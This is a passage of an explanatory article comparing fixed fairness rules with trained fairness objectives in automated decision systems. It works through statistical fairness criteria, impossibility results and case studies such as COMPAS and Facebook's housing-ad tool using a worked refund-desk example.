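# Fixed Fairness Rules and Trained Fairness Objectives in Automated Decision Systems

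## What a fairness rule is and what a trained fairness objective is

An automated decision system is software that uses data about people to decide how an organisation treats them, or to advise the staff who decide. Banks use such systems to approve loans, employers to shortlist applicants, and online platforms to choose which songs, news or goods to show a visitor. Most of these systems rely on patterns in past records, so they can repeat any unfairness in those records and treat one group worse than another, even if nobody intended it.

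Designers have two broad remedies. They can write a fixed fairness rule, which is a condition that code or procedure enforces whatever the system has learned. They can also give the system a trained fairness objective, which is a measure of fairness included in what the system is trained to achieve, so that training shifts its behaviour towards it. Both need a fairness criterion, a precise statement of what must be equal and for whom. One criterion might require equal refund rates for men and women, while a different one might require equal refund rates for men and women whose claims are genuine.

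### A decision in three steps

Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, reduces most of these systems to a pipeline in which a model turns a person's known characteristics into a prediction, and a decision rule turns the prediction into an action.

A customer of an online shop, for example, might ask the support desk for a refund because a parcel arrived broken or never arrived. The shop has on file the price, the days since delivery, the customer's earlier claims and the text of the message. These are the inputs to a model, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that turns the inputs into a score. Here the score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates the chance that the claim is genuine. A threshold is the cut-off that turns the score into an action. With a threshold of 0.6, the desk pays a claim that scores 0.65 and refuses one that scores 0.55.

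A person picks the threshold; training does not, as Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* points out. The pick depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives the simplest case: if both mistakes cost the same, the best cut-off is one half, and if a wrong "yes" costs much more than a wrong "no", the cut-off should go up. Suppose the shop loses 1.5 times as much by paying a bogus claim as by refusing a genuine one. Paying a claim with score p then has an expected cost of 1.5 × (1 − p), refusing it has an expected cost of p, and the two are equal at p = 0.6. (The sum leaves out what a wrongful refusal costs the customer, unless somebody decides to put it in.)

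The numbers inside the model come from data. Training runs the model over past claims whose outcomes the shop knows and changes the numbers a little each time so that the scores fit the outcomes better. The loss measures how badly the scores miss, and training reduces it. An ordinary loss doesn't take groups of people into account, so a model that works well for a large group and badly for a small one can still have a very low loss.

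*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the standard labels for the three stages at which fairness can enter this pipeline. Pre-processing changes the data before training, in-processing changes the training itself, and post-processing adjusts the finished model's predictions, thresholds or rankings without changing the model.

Changing the data can be as simple as giving some records more weight. The course text *Constrained Learning Algorithms* illustrates one such scheme, by Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, with a toy set of ten people. Four are non-citizens, and six have a favourable recorded outcome. If nationality and outcome were unrelated, 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the records should belong to non-citizens with a favourable outcome. Only one of the ten does. That record gets a weight of 0.24 / 0.1 = 2.4, so a mistake on it adds 2.4 times as much to the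 loss as it would without weighting.

Engineers can add a term that penalizes unfairness to the loss during training. After the model produces scores, they can move a threshold or reorder a list, even if their company bought the model from a vendor and cannot retrain it.

### Two cases, each with a rule and an objective

Suppose the support desk serves customers who write in their first language (group A) and customers who write in their second (group B). Claims from group B tend to score lower because clumsily worded claims were refused more often in the past records.

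A fixed rule for the desk could be a blindness rule, which forbids the system to use the protected trait as an input. For every claim, now and in the future, the software removes the customer's first language from the file before the model receives it. This does not make refund rates equal, because the wording of the message is still in the file and can reveal the customer's group. An input that reveals the group in this way is called a proxy.

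With a trained objective, the engineers extend the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (gap between the refund rates of A and B)

The penalty weight λ sets how much unfairness counts against accuracy. Suppose one candidate model has a prediction loss of 0.20 and a gap of 0.10, and another has a prediction loss of 0.22 and a gap of 0.02. At λ = 0.1, their totals are 0.210 and 0.222, so training selects the less fair model. At λ = 0.5, the totals are 0.25 and 0.23, so training selects the fairer one.

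The other running case is an online marketplace that ranks sellers' goods. A shopper types "kettle" and a hundred offers match. The model uses inputs such as price, delivery time and customer ratings to score each offer by the chance that the shopper will buy it, and the action is a list in order of score. An offer's place in the list matters here, rather than whether its score passes a threshold. Shoppers mostly look at the top, so a tiny difference in score can mean a large difference in attention. Small sellers with few ratings rank lower, sell less, and so collect even fewer ratings. Baumann describes how recommendation systems can widen a popularity gap in this way when popularity counts as a sign of quality.

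A marketplace could adopt a re-ranking rule, in which code reorders the model's list so that at least three of the first ten places go to small sellers. It could instead train the model with a loss that penalizes the gap in exposure between small and large sellers, where exposure is the attention an item can expect from its positions in ranked lists. The rule applies to each list separately, while the objective is an average over many searches, so a model can do well on the objective and still show no small sellers to someone searching for a kettle.

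The rule is sometimes impossible to satisfy. If only two small sellers offer kettles, no reordering will meet it, so someone has to decide beforehand what happens in that case. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a proposed format for documenting such methods, notes more generally that a method with a fairness guarantee fails if the constraint is unachievable. With a trained objective, the loss is a bit higher in such cases and training continues.

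### What the contrast runs together

Fairness designs can differ independently in who states the criterion, when the system enforces it, and whether a breach is impossible or only penalized. People usually describe the choice as one between rigid, certain rules that humans write and flexible, approximate objectives that machines learn. That describes the two extremes fairly but obscures these separate differences.

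The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes three kinds of automation by where the decision rules come from. The first puts rules that people worked out by hand into software, as when an agency codes its existing conditions for a benefit. The second uses machine learning to copy informal human judgment, as in automatic essay grading. The third finds rules in data about outcomes, such as who repaid a loan. The chapter is about whole decisions, but the division also applies to fairness, and it shows that the popular picture of trained objectives is wrong. In the formula above, a designer wrote the criterion, "gap between the refund rates of A and B", and the model learned only how to score claims. For a model to learn what fairness is, the designers would have to show it many decisions that people had judged fair or unfair and let it infer the standard,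 in which case possibly nobody could write the criterion down.

Training ends before the first real claim arrives, so a model's fairness reflects the customers in its records. If next year's customers differ, nothing in the model corrects for it. By contrast, the system applies a decision-time rule to each new claim or list. Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Shields*, make the same distinction between design-time methods, which change the data or the loss, and run-time methods, which intervene in the decisions of a system already in use.

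The difference between ruling out a violation and penalizing it is probably the one that matters most to someone who has to answer for the system. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed penalty changes the meaning of a requirement. A constraint sets a level, such as "a gap of at most 0.02", and anyone can check whether the model meets it. A penalty weight of 0.5 sets no level, so the resulting gap is a by-product, and an engineer who lowers the weight relaxes the requirement while seeming only to tune the model. They advise using penalties for preferences and constraints for non-negotiable requirements. This seems right, though the designer still has to decide whether fairness is a preference or a requirement in the case at hand.

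A violation is "impossible" only if the code is correct, and programmers sometimes mistranslate policies or fill the gaps in a vague one with their own decisions. The guarantee also covers only what the code checks. The blindness rule makes it impossible for the model to receive a customer's first language, but it doesn't guarantee equal refund rates.

### Designs that fall between

Once the questions are apart, plenty of designs turn out to be neither pure rule nor pure objective.

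| Design | Who states the criterion | When it acts | Can a breach occur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the gap in refund rates | Designer | Training | Yes, at a cost in the loss |
| Hard limit on that gap during training | Designer | Training | Not on the training data, but possibly on new claims |
| Ban on any model whose score falls as the delivery delay grows | Designer | Training | No, for any claim |
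| Program that overrules the model to keep the gap within a limit | Designer | Decision time | No, at the end of a set period |
| Filter that has learned from people's verdicts and holds back unfair refusals | Model, from examples | Decision time | Yes, where the filter misses one |

The hard limit is the case most likely to mislead. Engineers can require training to end with a gap of at most 0.02, and with luck and a suitable method it will, but that gap is measured on the past claims in the training data. Because the model has been fitted to those claims, including their random quirks, the gap tends to be smaller on them than on new claims. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, ask whether a classifier with 80% parity between groups on its training examples will still have 80% on new data.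 They answer "not quite" and expect slight violations as a matter of course. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, call this problem fairness overfitting and define its size as the expected gap on fresh data minus the gap on the training data.

Some methods can narrow the difference. Cotter and colleagues enforce the limit on a second set of cases, separate from the one that shapes the model. *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (Xue, Sun and Yurochkin, 2023) reformulates the limit so that it holds for the whole population with a probability the user chooses in advance, such as 95%. This guarantee applies only to the population that supplied the training data, so if a shop starts selling in a new country, it does not cover the customers there.

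Some constraints imposed in training are certain to hold. *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (Wang and Gupta, 2020) describes one that limits the direction in which a score may move. If the model is f(x, z), where z is the input of ethical interest and x is everything else, the constraint requires that f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z) for every x, every z and every positive δ. At the support desk, z might be the number of days a parcel was late. With all else equal, a longer delay could then raise the refund score or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. Training searches only among functions that satisfy the constraint, so the model cannot violate it, even on a claim unlike any in the records.

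The limit on the gap has no such guarantee because a gap is an average over a collection of claims and changes when the collection does, whereas the direction of a curve is a property of the function itself. By the definitions above, Wang and Gupta's constraint is therefore a fixed fairness rule, even though it is imposed entirely during training. The hard limit on the gap looks like a rule but is a trained objective.

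However, the shape constraint only governs comparisons between claims that are identical except for the delay. Customers with late parcels could still have lower scores on average if their claims are weaker in other respects, and Wang and Gupta show that their constraint alone does not rule this out. They call the constraint deontological, a rule about how the model may treat a case, and contrast it with consequentialist criteria, which concern how groups fare in the aggregate.

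The fairness shield of Cano and colleagues intervenes at decision time to guarantee that a series of decisions, taken together, stays within a fairness limit. Their example is a company in a bilingual country that hires a customer service team one applicant at a time and wants the numbers of speakers of the two languages to differ by no more than a tenth of the team. For each applicant, the shield, a separate program, receives the language group, the model's recommendation and the penalty for overruling it, then makes the final decision. The designers compute the shield's policy backwards from the end of the hiring round, assigning an infinite penalty to every ending outside the limit and no further penalty to the rest. The shield therefore never takes a step after which a breach might become unavoidable. Among the safe steps, it takes the one with the lowest expected penalty, which it calculates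 using a forecast of future applicants that may come from data. If the forecast is poor, the shield incurs a larger penalty than necessary, but the limit still holds.

Enforcing fairness at decision time does not by itself make it certain. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) deliberately uses a softer condition, under which fairness is highly probable over short periods and there is a guarantee about where the decisions settle in the long run.

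The filter in the last row of the table combines a learned criterion with strict enforcement. The shop trains a second model on refusals that people have judged fair or unfair, and code holds back every refusal the model flags until a member of staff has read it. The accuracy of its flags depends on the examples and on how well the model learned from them, so stricter code would not improve it.

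## Choosing a fairness criterion

A rule and an objective can both implement the wrong criterion, and there are many to choose from. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) lists eleven that compare predictions with actual outcomes, not counting those about inputs, causes or pairs of individuals. Eight criteria cover most of what designers use for yes-or-no decisions about people. (Ranked lists need criteria about exposure, and queues need criteria about waiting.) Each of the eight rests on a moral idea that most people would find reasonable, yet the same decisions can be fair under one and unfair under another.

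### The refund table

Suppose the support desk has handled 1,000 claims from group A, the first-language writers, and 1,000 from group B, the second-language writers. The model gave each claim one of four scores, and the shop later established which claims were valid, meaning that the fault was real and the refund policy covered it. An invalid claim is not necessarily dishonest, because the customer may have misread the policy.

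| Score | A: claims | A: valid | B: claims | B: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 270 | 100 | 90 |
| 0.7 | 300 | 210 | 200 | 140 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 80 | 300 | 120 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 20 | 400 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 580 | 1,000 | 390 |

The share of valid claims in a group is its base rate, here 58% for A and 39% for B. The desk pays every claim that scores 0.7 or above, with these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
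|---|---|---|
| Share of all claims paid | 60.0% | 30.0% |
| Share of valid claims paid | 82.8% | 59.0% |
| Share of invalid claims paid | 28.6% | 11.5% |
| Share of paid claims that were valid (precision) | 80.0% | 76.7% |

In group A, for instance, the desk pays 480 of the 580 valid claims (270 + 210), or 82.8%, and 120 of the 420 invalid ones (30 + 90), or 28.6%.

In the formulas that follow, G is the customer's group, X is everything else in the file, and S is the score. D = 1 means the desk pays the claim, and Y = 1 means the claim is valid. P(D = 1 | G = A) is the probability that the desk pays a claim, given that it comes from group A. In the table, this probability is 60%.

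### Ignoring the group, or equalizing the results

A blindness rule requires the decision to stay the same whatever the group, if the rest of the file is the same:

D(x, A) = D(x, B) for every x

The case for ignoring group membership is that a person's group has no bearing on how they should be treated. A common objection is that other data can reveal the group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls such proxies redundant encodings. A stronger objection applies even if nobody could guess the group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) shows that ignoring a trait can harm the people this was supposed to protect. Its example is COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In data from Broward County, Florida, fewer than half of the women with a score of seven reoffended,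 against more than 60% of the men. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. A court that relies on the score and ignores sex will therefore detain some women who pose less risk than men it releases. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason.

The refund desk could have the same problem. Vague wording may be a warning sign from a native speaker but mean nothing from someone writing in a second language. A model that isn't given the customer's first language has to treat both cases alike.

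Demographic parity goes straight to the results:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

Demographic parity reflects the view that a benefit should reach each group in proportion to its size. It appeals to people who distrust the records of who deserved the benefit, because its formula does not include Y. The refund desk fails this criterion badly, since it approves 60% of requests from one group and 30% from the other.

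But the absence of Y is also the main objection to this criterion. As Hardt and colleagues point out, a perfect model would fail it whenever base rates differ. A desk that paid every valid claim and no others would pay 58% of A's claims and 39% of B's, which seems to wrong no one. A malicious desk, however, can pass. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a "self-fulfilling prophecy", in which a firm deliberately picks unqualified members of a group to justify discriminating against the group later. Suppose the desk pays 300 of B's claims from the 0.1 band on top of the 300 it already pays. Both groups now have 60% of their claims paid, but about 270 of the extra payments go to invalid claims. Precision in group B drops to 43%, which a manager could cite as a reason to distrust that group's claims.

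### Comparing claims that deserve the same answer

Hardt and colleagues proposed a pair of criteria that bring desert back in. Equal opportunity compares only people who ought to receive the favourable decision:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

The moral idea behind equal opportunity is easy to explain to a customer. If the shop owes you money, your chance of getting it should not depend on your group. The refund desk fails this standard because it turns away 17% of valid claims from group A and 41% from group B.

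Equal opportunity requires knowing Y. The refund table stipulates it, but a real shop may have only its own past decisions. If staff used to refuse clumsily worded claims, its records mark many valid claims from B as invalid, and a model can satisfy equal opportunity on those records while repeating every one of those refusals. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about policing. Arrest records partly reflect where the police patrol, so Y = 0 means only that nobody caught the person, and equal opportunity does not correct for this. Before adopting the criterion, I would first check whether the recorded Y is reliable, ahead of any question about algorithms.

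Equalized odds adds the same condition for people who ought not to receive the favourable decision:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

People in the same position should face the same risk of a false positive and the same risk of a false negative. Hardt and colleagues also like the incentive this creates, because a firm then needs a model that is accurate for minority groups as well as the majority.

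Corbett-Davies and Goel object that a group's error rates depend on how many of its cases are clear-cut, as well as on how the system treats each case. The refund desk applies one cut-off to everybody, so a claim with a score of 0.7 gets paid whoever wrote it. But more of B's valid claims score around 0.4, just below the cut-off, so more of them are denied. To equalize the error rates, the desk would have to treat equally strong claims differently depending on the group.

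Hedden turns this into a thought experiment. Each person gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The method predicts heads for every coin labelled above 0.5. Room A happens to contain twelve coins labelled 0.75 and eight labelled 0.125, while room B has ten labelled 0.6 and ten labelled 0.4. In each room ten of the twenty coins land heads, so the base rates are equal. Of the coins that land tails, the method wrongly predicts heads for 30% in room A and 40% in room B. Of those that land heads, it wrongly predicts tails for 10% in room A and 40% in room B. Nobody is treated unfairly, because the method uses only the label, and no other method would predict better. Hedden concludes that fairness does not require equal error rates, though unequal ones may be evidence of a problem.

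A reply to Hedden, summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, accepts his conclusion for some systems but argues that his reasoning does not apply to most of those now in use. Hedden concedes that rooms differ from race and sex in two important ways: they have no history of oppression, and they do not influence what people's files contain. The coin example shows that a gap in error rates does not by itself prove unfairness, but the shop still needs to explain its own gap.

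Calibration is the one statistical criterion that survives Hedden's example:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s

A score should be equally good evidence about anyone. In the refund table, 210 of A's 300 claims at 0.7 are valid, and so are 140 of B's 200, which is 70% both times. The other three bands work out too, so the scores are perfectly calibrated, and the desk still fails demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. It even misses equal precision, by 3.3 points, because half of A's paid claims come from the 0.9 band and only a third of B's do. (Some authors drop the final "= s". As Corbett-Davies and Goel note, a score that ran exactly backwards would then pass.)

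A shop acting in bad faith can easily satisfy calibration. Suppose it gives every claim from group B the same score, 0.39. Since 39% of those claims are valid, the score is calibrated. But it is below the cut-off, so the shop pays nobody in group B, including the 230 people with valid claims whom it used to pay. Corbett-Davies and Goel link this to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. A bank that judges applicants by neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history, can have calibrated scores and still turn away creditworthy people. Designers can also cause this through carelessness, by leaving out an input that distinguishes strong claims from weak ones.

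### Like cases alike

All the formulas with Y in them compare averages, and an average can hide a great deal. Individual fairness drops the groups and compares every pair of claims x and x′:

|P(D = 1 | x) − P(D = 1 | x′)| ≤ d(x, x′)

The distance d runs from 0 to 1 and measures how different two claims are for the purpose at hand. At a distance of 0.05, two claims' chances of a refund may differ by at most five percentage points. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) relates the idea to Aristotle's conception of "justice as consistency".

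A sharp cut-off usually breaks this condition. Claims with scores of 0.59 and 0.61 may be almost identical, but with a threshold of 0.6 the first has no chance of a refund and the second is certain to get one. Dwork and colleagues therefore allow partly random decisions, so that the chance of a refund can rise gradually with the strength of the claim.

Dwork and colleagues describe finding d as one of the most challenging parts of their proposal, and suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organization might supply a public version, open to revision. The criterion's effect depends on which d is chosen. If d counts clumsy wording as a relevant difference, two customers with identically broken kettles can be "unlike" because one worded the claim clumsily, and the criterion permits the desk to refuse one of them. It also places little restriction on how the desk treats claims that are far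 apart under d, so if most of group B's claims are far from most of group A's, the groups can fare very differently.

Counterfactual fairness asks about one person in two possible worlds. Kusner and colleagues require that

P(D[G←A] = 1 | X = x, G = g) = P(D[G←B] = 1 | X = x, G = g)

where D[G←A] is the decision the desk would have made had this customer belonged to group A. To work it out, an analyst needs a causal model, meaning a set of equations for what influences what. The analyst first infers the hidden background facts from the file, such as what really happened to the parcel. Next comes the switch of group. Then the analyst recomputes everything that group membership influences, including the wording of the message, and finally the decision. A counterfactual test is cruder, because it changes only a sign of membership, such as a name, and leaves the rest of the file as it was.

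The moral idea is that nobody should lose out because of their group, even indirectly. Kusner and colleagues illustrate it with car insurance. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that uses car colour and ignores race will overcharge members of that race, even if it ignores race in order to be fair. In the simple linear version of the example, adding race to the model removes the unfairness.

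The criterion is only as good as the causal model, and data alone seldom show which model is right. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that someone must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and how close they are to the actual one. For example, if a customer's first language were different, someone would have to decide whether their schooling and country would stay the same.

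Sometimes there is no suitable counterpart. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, imagine an employer that denies a bonus to every woman, in a country where only women may take three months' parental leave. No man could have a file otherwise identical to that of a woman who has taken the leave, so a test that changes only her sex cannot expose the discrimination. They propose instead that a decision is fair if some minimal set of facts, none of them a protected trait, is enough to explain it, given which combinations of facts are possible. Here the only minimal explanation is that she is a woman, so the refusal is unfair by this criterion.

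*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that the two criteria are basically equivalent, but *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects that claim.

### Priority to the worst off

Most of the criteria so far require something to be equal between groups, and a shop can always achieve this by making the better-off group worse off. Philosophers call this levelling down. At the refund desk, the shop could satisfy equal opportunity by refusing about 138 more valid claims from group A, which would lower A's rate to B's 59% without giving anyone in group B more money. This also happens outside thought experiments. Baumann identifies cases in which constraints meant to improve fairness leave certain subgroups significantly worse off.

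Priority to the worst off replaces the gap with a level. If L_A and L_B are the average losses that the two groups suffer, the designer chooses the system that makes

max(L_A, L_B)

as small as possible. The idea owes much to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the people with least. Take L to be the share of valid claims refused. The desk's present loss is 41% for B and 17% for A, and only a change that helps B counts as an improvement. Strictly speaking, the formula scores the levelled-down desk as a tie with the present one, since B's loss is the same in both. The usual repair is to break ties in favour of the next group up.

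The strongest objection to the criterion is that it would accept a large loss for A in exchange for a tiny gain for B, as long as B remained the worse off. The criterion also depends on what L includes. If L includes only wrongful refusals, the best desk pays every claim, so the designer must also choose a weight for invalid payments, which the criterion does not specify.

### Why the criteria collide

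A designer might hope to satisfy several criteria at once and so avoid choosing. Simple arithmetic usually rules this out. Take a group of N claims with base rate p. Let t be the share of valid claims that the desk pays, f the share of invalid claims that it pays, and q the precision. The desk then pays tpN valid claims and f(1 − p)N invalid ones. Among paid claims, the ratio of invalid to valid is (1 − q)/q, so

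f(1 − p) = tp × (1 − q)/q

and therefore

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − q)/q × t

For group A this gives 1.381 × 0.25 × 0.828 = 0.286, as in the table. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, draws the consequence. If two groups have the same precision q and the same t, then f has to differ in proportion to p/(1 − p), which is 1.381 for A and 0.639 for B. Equal precision and equalized odds cannot hold together unless the base rates are equal or the desk pays no invalid claims. (A desk that pays no valid claims escapes too, for what that is worth.)

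Suppose a redesigned desk satisfies equalized odds by paying 80% of valid claims and 20% of invalid ones in both groups. In group A it pays 464 valid and 84 invalid claims, a precision of 84.7%. In group B it pays 312 valid and 122 invalid claims, a precision of 71.9%. A payment to group B is therefore nearly twice as likely to be a mistake as a payment to group A, which would give an auditor who noticed a reason to inspect B's refunds more closely.

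ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the COMPAS risk score labeled black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind the score, answered that the label was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right about the numbers. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so an equally reliable label had to have unequal error rates.

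Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone applies a cut-off. They ask for calibration, for the same average score among valid claims in each group, and for the same average score among invalid ones. Their proof uses two linear equations, but the result also follows from the identity above. Imagine that the desk pays each claim by lottery, with a chance equal to its score. The share of valid claims paid is then, on average, the mean score of valid claims. Call it y, and let x be the mean score of invalid claims. Because the scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of valid claims, so the desk pays as many claims as there are valid ones, and precision is y as well. Putting y in place of both t and q gives

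x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)/y × y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

If two groups have different values of p, they can share the same x and y only when prediction is perfect (y = 1 and x = 0). The scores in the refund table are far from perfect. Valid claims average 0.731 in A and 0.592 in B, and invalid claims average 0.371 in A and 0.261 in B. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so replacing the model with a conscientious human scorer would not help.

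Some smaller combinations of criteria are possible. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) shows that equal opportunity and equal precision can coexist, but with unequal false positive rates. If the desk achieved 80% on both measures in both groups, it would pay 27.6% of invalid claims in A and 12.8% in B. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) finds that calibration is compatible with one equal error rate, but that any method of achieving both does no better than randomizing some of an existing model's predictions. On the refund table, the result would be absurd. To bring the average score of A's valid claims down to B's while keeping calibration, the shop could replace 92% of A's scores, picked at random, with the group average of 0.58. With a cut-off of 0.6, none of those customers would get a refund, however strong their claims.

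Researchers draw different lessons from these results. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that almost any set of scores can reasonably be criticized as biased. Corbett-Davies and Goel are less concerned because they think the conflicting criteria were poor to begin with. They would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one cut-off to everybody, provided that mistakes are about equally harmful for all. Kusner and colleagues argue that if group membership influences Y, the decision should not be based on Y. They disagree about which differences between groups a decision may reflect, and mathematics cannot settle that question. For a refund desk with trustworthy records, equal opportunity is the strongest choice, since a wrongful refusal is the mistake that hurts a customer. The case for it is much weaker if the records are untrustworthy.

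### How much a tolerance helps

The conflict remains even if the rates only need to match approximately. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that scores can nearly satisfy all three of their conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. If valid claims have an average score of 0.73 in both groups, the refund desk's base rates of 58% and 39% force a 20-point gap between the groups' average scores for invalid claims. With base rates of 50% and 48%, the gap is two points, which few people would call unjust. Better prediction also narrows the gap. If valid claims averaged 0.95, the refund desk's gap would be under four points.

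A designer can also accept a small gap between the groups on each measure. Suppose the desk pays 80% of valid claims in A with a precision of 85%, and 85% of valid claims in B with a precision of 80%. It then pays 19.5% of A's invalid claims and 13.6% of B's, so the gaps on all three measures are under six points. The scores in the table are too coarse to allow this, but a better model might. The theorems rule out exact equality on all three measures, but a policy that tolerates gaps of several points may have more options than people often take the theorems to allow.

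Changing the shared threshold is a less promising option. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example of two groups with base rates of 50% and 30% and finds that no shared threshold equalizes their error rates. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 brings its false-positive rate to 26.9%, the same as the first group's, but equally strong cases then get different decisions.

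*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) shows that even a single fairness criterion, equal average loss for two groups, can raise the loss for the whole population. If even the best possible rule makes some mistakes on one group, then under exact equality the population's average loss can be no lower than the lowest achievable for that group. On the refund table, counting both kinds of mistake equally, the present cut-off is already the best available and gives error rates of 22% for A and 23% for B. Equality would raise the overall rate from 22.5% to at least 23%, and the way to reach it with the fewest added mistakes is to make ten more on group A. This is levelling down again, though the effect here is small. The increase can be much larger where one group is much harder to predict.

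Than's second theorem assumes clean data from which a perfect rule can in principle be learned. It shows that for any learning method, there are tasks where the expected ratio of one group's error to the other's is at least 1/4 (with a floor under the denominator). Than takes this to mean that finite data make unequal performance unavoidable. The theorem seems weaker than that, since a ratio of 1, which is perfect equality, satisfies the bound. Than's accompanying explanation is more persuasive. A small group supplies few examples, so a model can do well overall and still learn that group badly. A third result covers models too simple to capture a pattern specific to one group, where more data would not help. A shop that finds a gap should ask whether it comes from the claims, a shortage of examples or the model, because the remedies differ.

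### Which criteria suit which design

Code can enforce a condition directly only if it can check that condition when the decision is made. For example, it can easily check whether a file contains a forbidden field. Equal opportunity depends on whether a claim is valid, which the claims desk has not yet determined at that point, so rules for equal opportunity have to rely on estimates from past claims.

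It is easier to train a model to meet fairness criteria based on averages, but criteria based on pairs of people can also be used. *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues) defines both individual and group criteria as penalties on pairs of people from different groups with similar outcomes. The individual penalty squares each difference in prediction and then adds the squares, so every disparity counts. The group penalty adds the differences first and then squares the total, so a difference of +0.2 in one pair cancels −0.2 in another.

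Most of these designs require data on who belongs to which group. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) points out that designers cannot apply group or counterfactual criteria directly when these data are incomplete. A penalty requires the data only during training, but a group-specific threshold requires them for every new claim.

| Criterion | As a fixed rule | As a training objective | Group data |
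|---|---|---|---|
| Blindness | Easy: remove the field | Little to gain | Only to check for proxies |
| Demographic parity | Fairly easy: quotas or group-specific thresholds | Suitable: penalize the gap | Yes |
| Equal opportunity | Indirect: thresholds set from past claims | Suitable, if the records of validity are sound | Yes, with outcomes |
| Equalized odds | Harder: may need partly random decisions | Suitable, on the same condition | Yes, with outcomes |
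| Calibration | Awkward: concerns scores, not single decisions | Suitable: accurate scores tend towards it | Yes, with outcomes |
| Individual fairness | Possible once people agree on a distance | Suitable: penalize differences between similar people | Not for the distance version; yes for Berk and colleagues' penalty |
| Counterfactual fairness | Possible: use only inputs that the group does not influence | Possible, with a causal model | Yes, with a causal model |
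| Priority to the worst off | Awkward: compares whole systems | Suitable: minimize the worst group's loss | Yes |

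## Writing fairness as a fixed rule

People who write a fairness rule for yes-or-no decisions usually choose a blindness rule, a quota (a minimum share of favourable decisions for a group) or a group-specific threshold (a separate cut-off score for each group). These rules need different information at the moment of decision and affect the refund desk very differently.

### Withholding the protected trait

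To apply a blindness rule, engineers delete the forbidden fields from the training records and from every new claim, so the claims desk doesn't need to know a customer's group. The rule guarantees that two claims with the same remaining fields get the same decision, but it doesn't guarantee anything about how often each group gets paid.

The refund desk already applies a single cut-off without using group membership. Forbidding its use therefore doesn't change the gaps in refund rates, either for all claims or for valid ones, because the scores themselves differ between groups.

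In 2019 Facebook settled a lawsuit about discriminatory housing ads, which gave researchers a chance to test such a rule on a very large system. Facebook agreed to change a tool that takes an advertiser's list of people and finds other users who resemble them. For housing, credit and job ads, the new version had to ignore age, gender, zip code and several other profile fields. Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, built lists from public voter records and ran the same ad through both versions. When the list contained only women, the old tool's audience was 96.1% female and the new tool's was 91.2% female. Facebook's delivery system adds some skew of its own (a list that was half male reached an audience about 70% male), but it affects both versions alike, so their results can still be compared. People's online behavior apparently reveals enough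 about their gender to make up for the missing field, and the researchers do not think Facebook implemented the rule badly.

Blindness can also make a model rank people wrongly, as the COMPAS scores for women showed. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) simulates college admissions, holding the share of admitted students who end up with a low grade average at 14%. Black students make up 7% of those admitted when the model ignores race and 19% when it uses race. Test scores and other school records predict college grades differently for black and white students, so the blind model puts some students who belong in the safest tenth in the second-riskiest. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a similar result from a selective American college. Removing race from the college's ranking algorithms made the top-ranked pool less diverse without meaningfully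 improving its academic merit, and made the outcome more arbitrary for most applicants.

### Looking for proxies

The obvious fix is to delete the proxies too, but only some are easy to identify, such as the postcodes in a lending example from *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025). Others exist only as combinations of data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that a name on a CV can reveal gender by itself, while a browsing history reveals it through many visits that would each reveal little alone.

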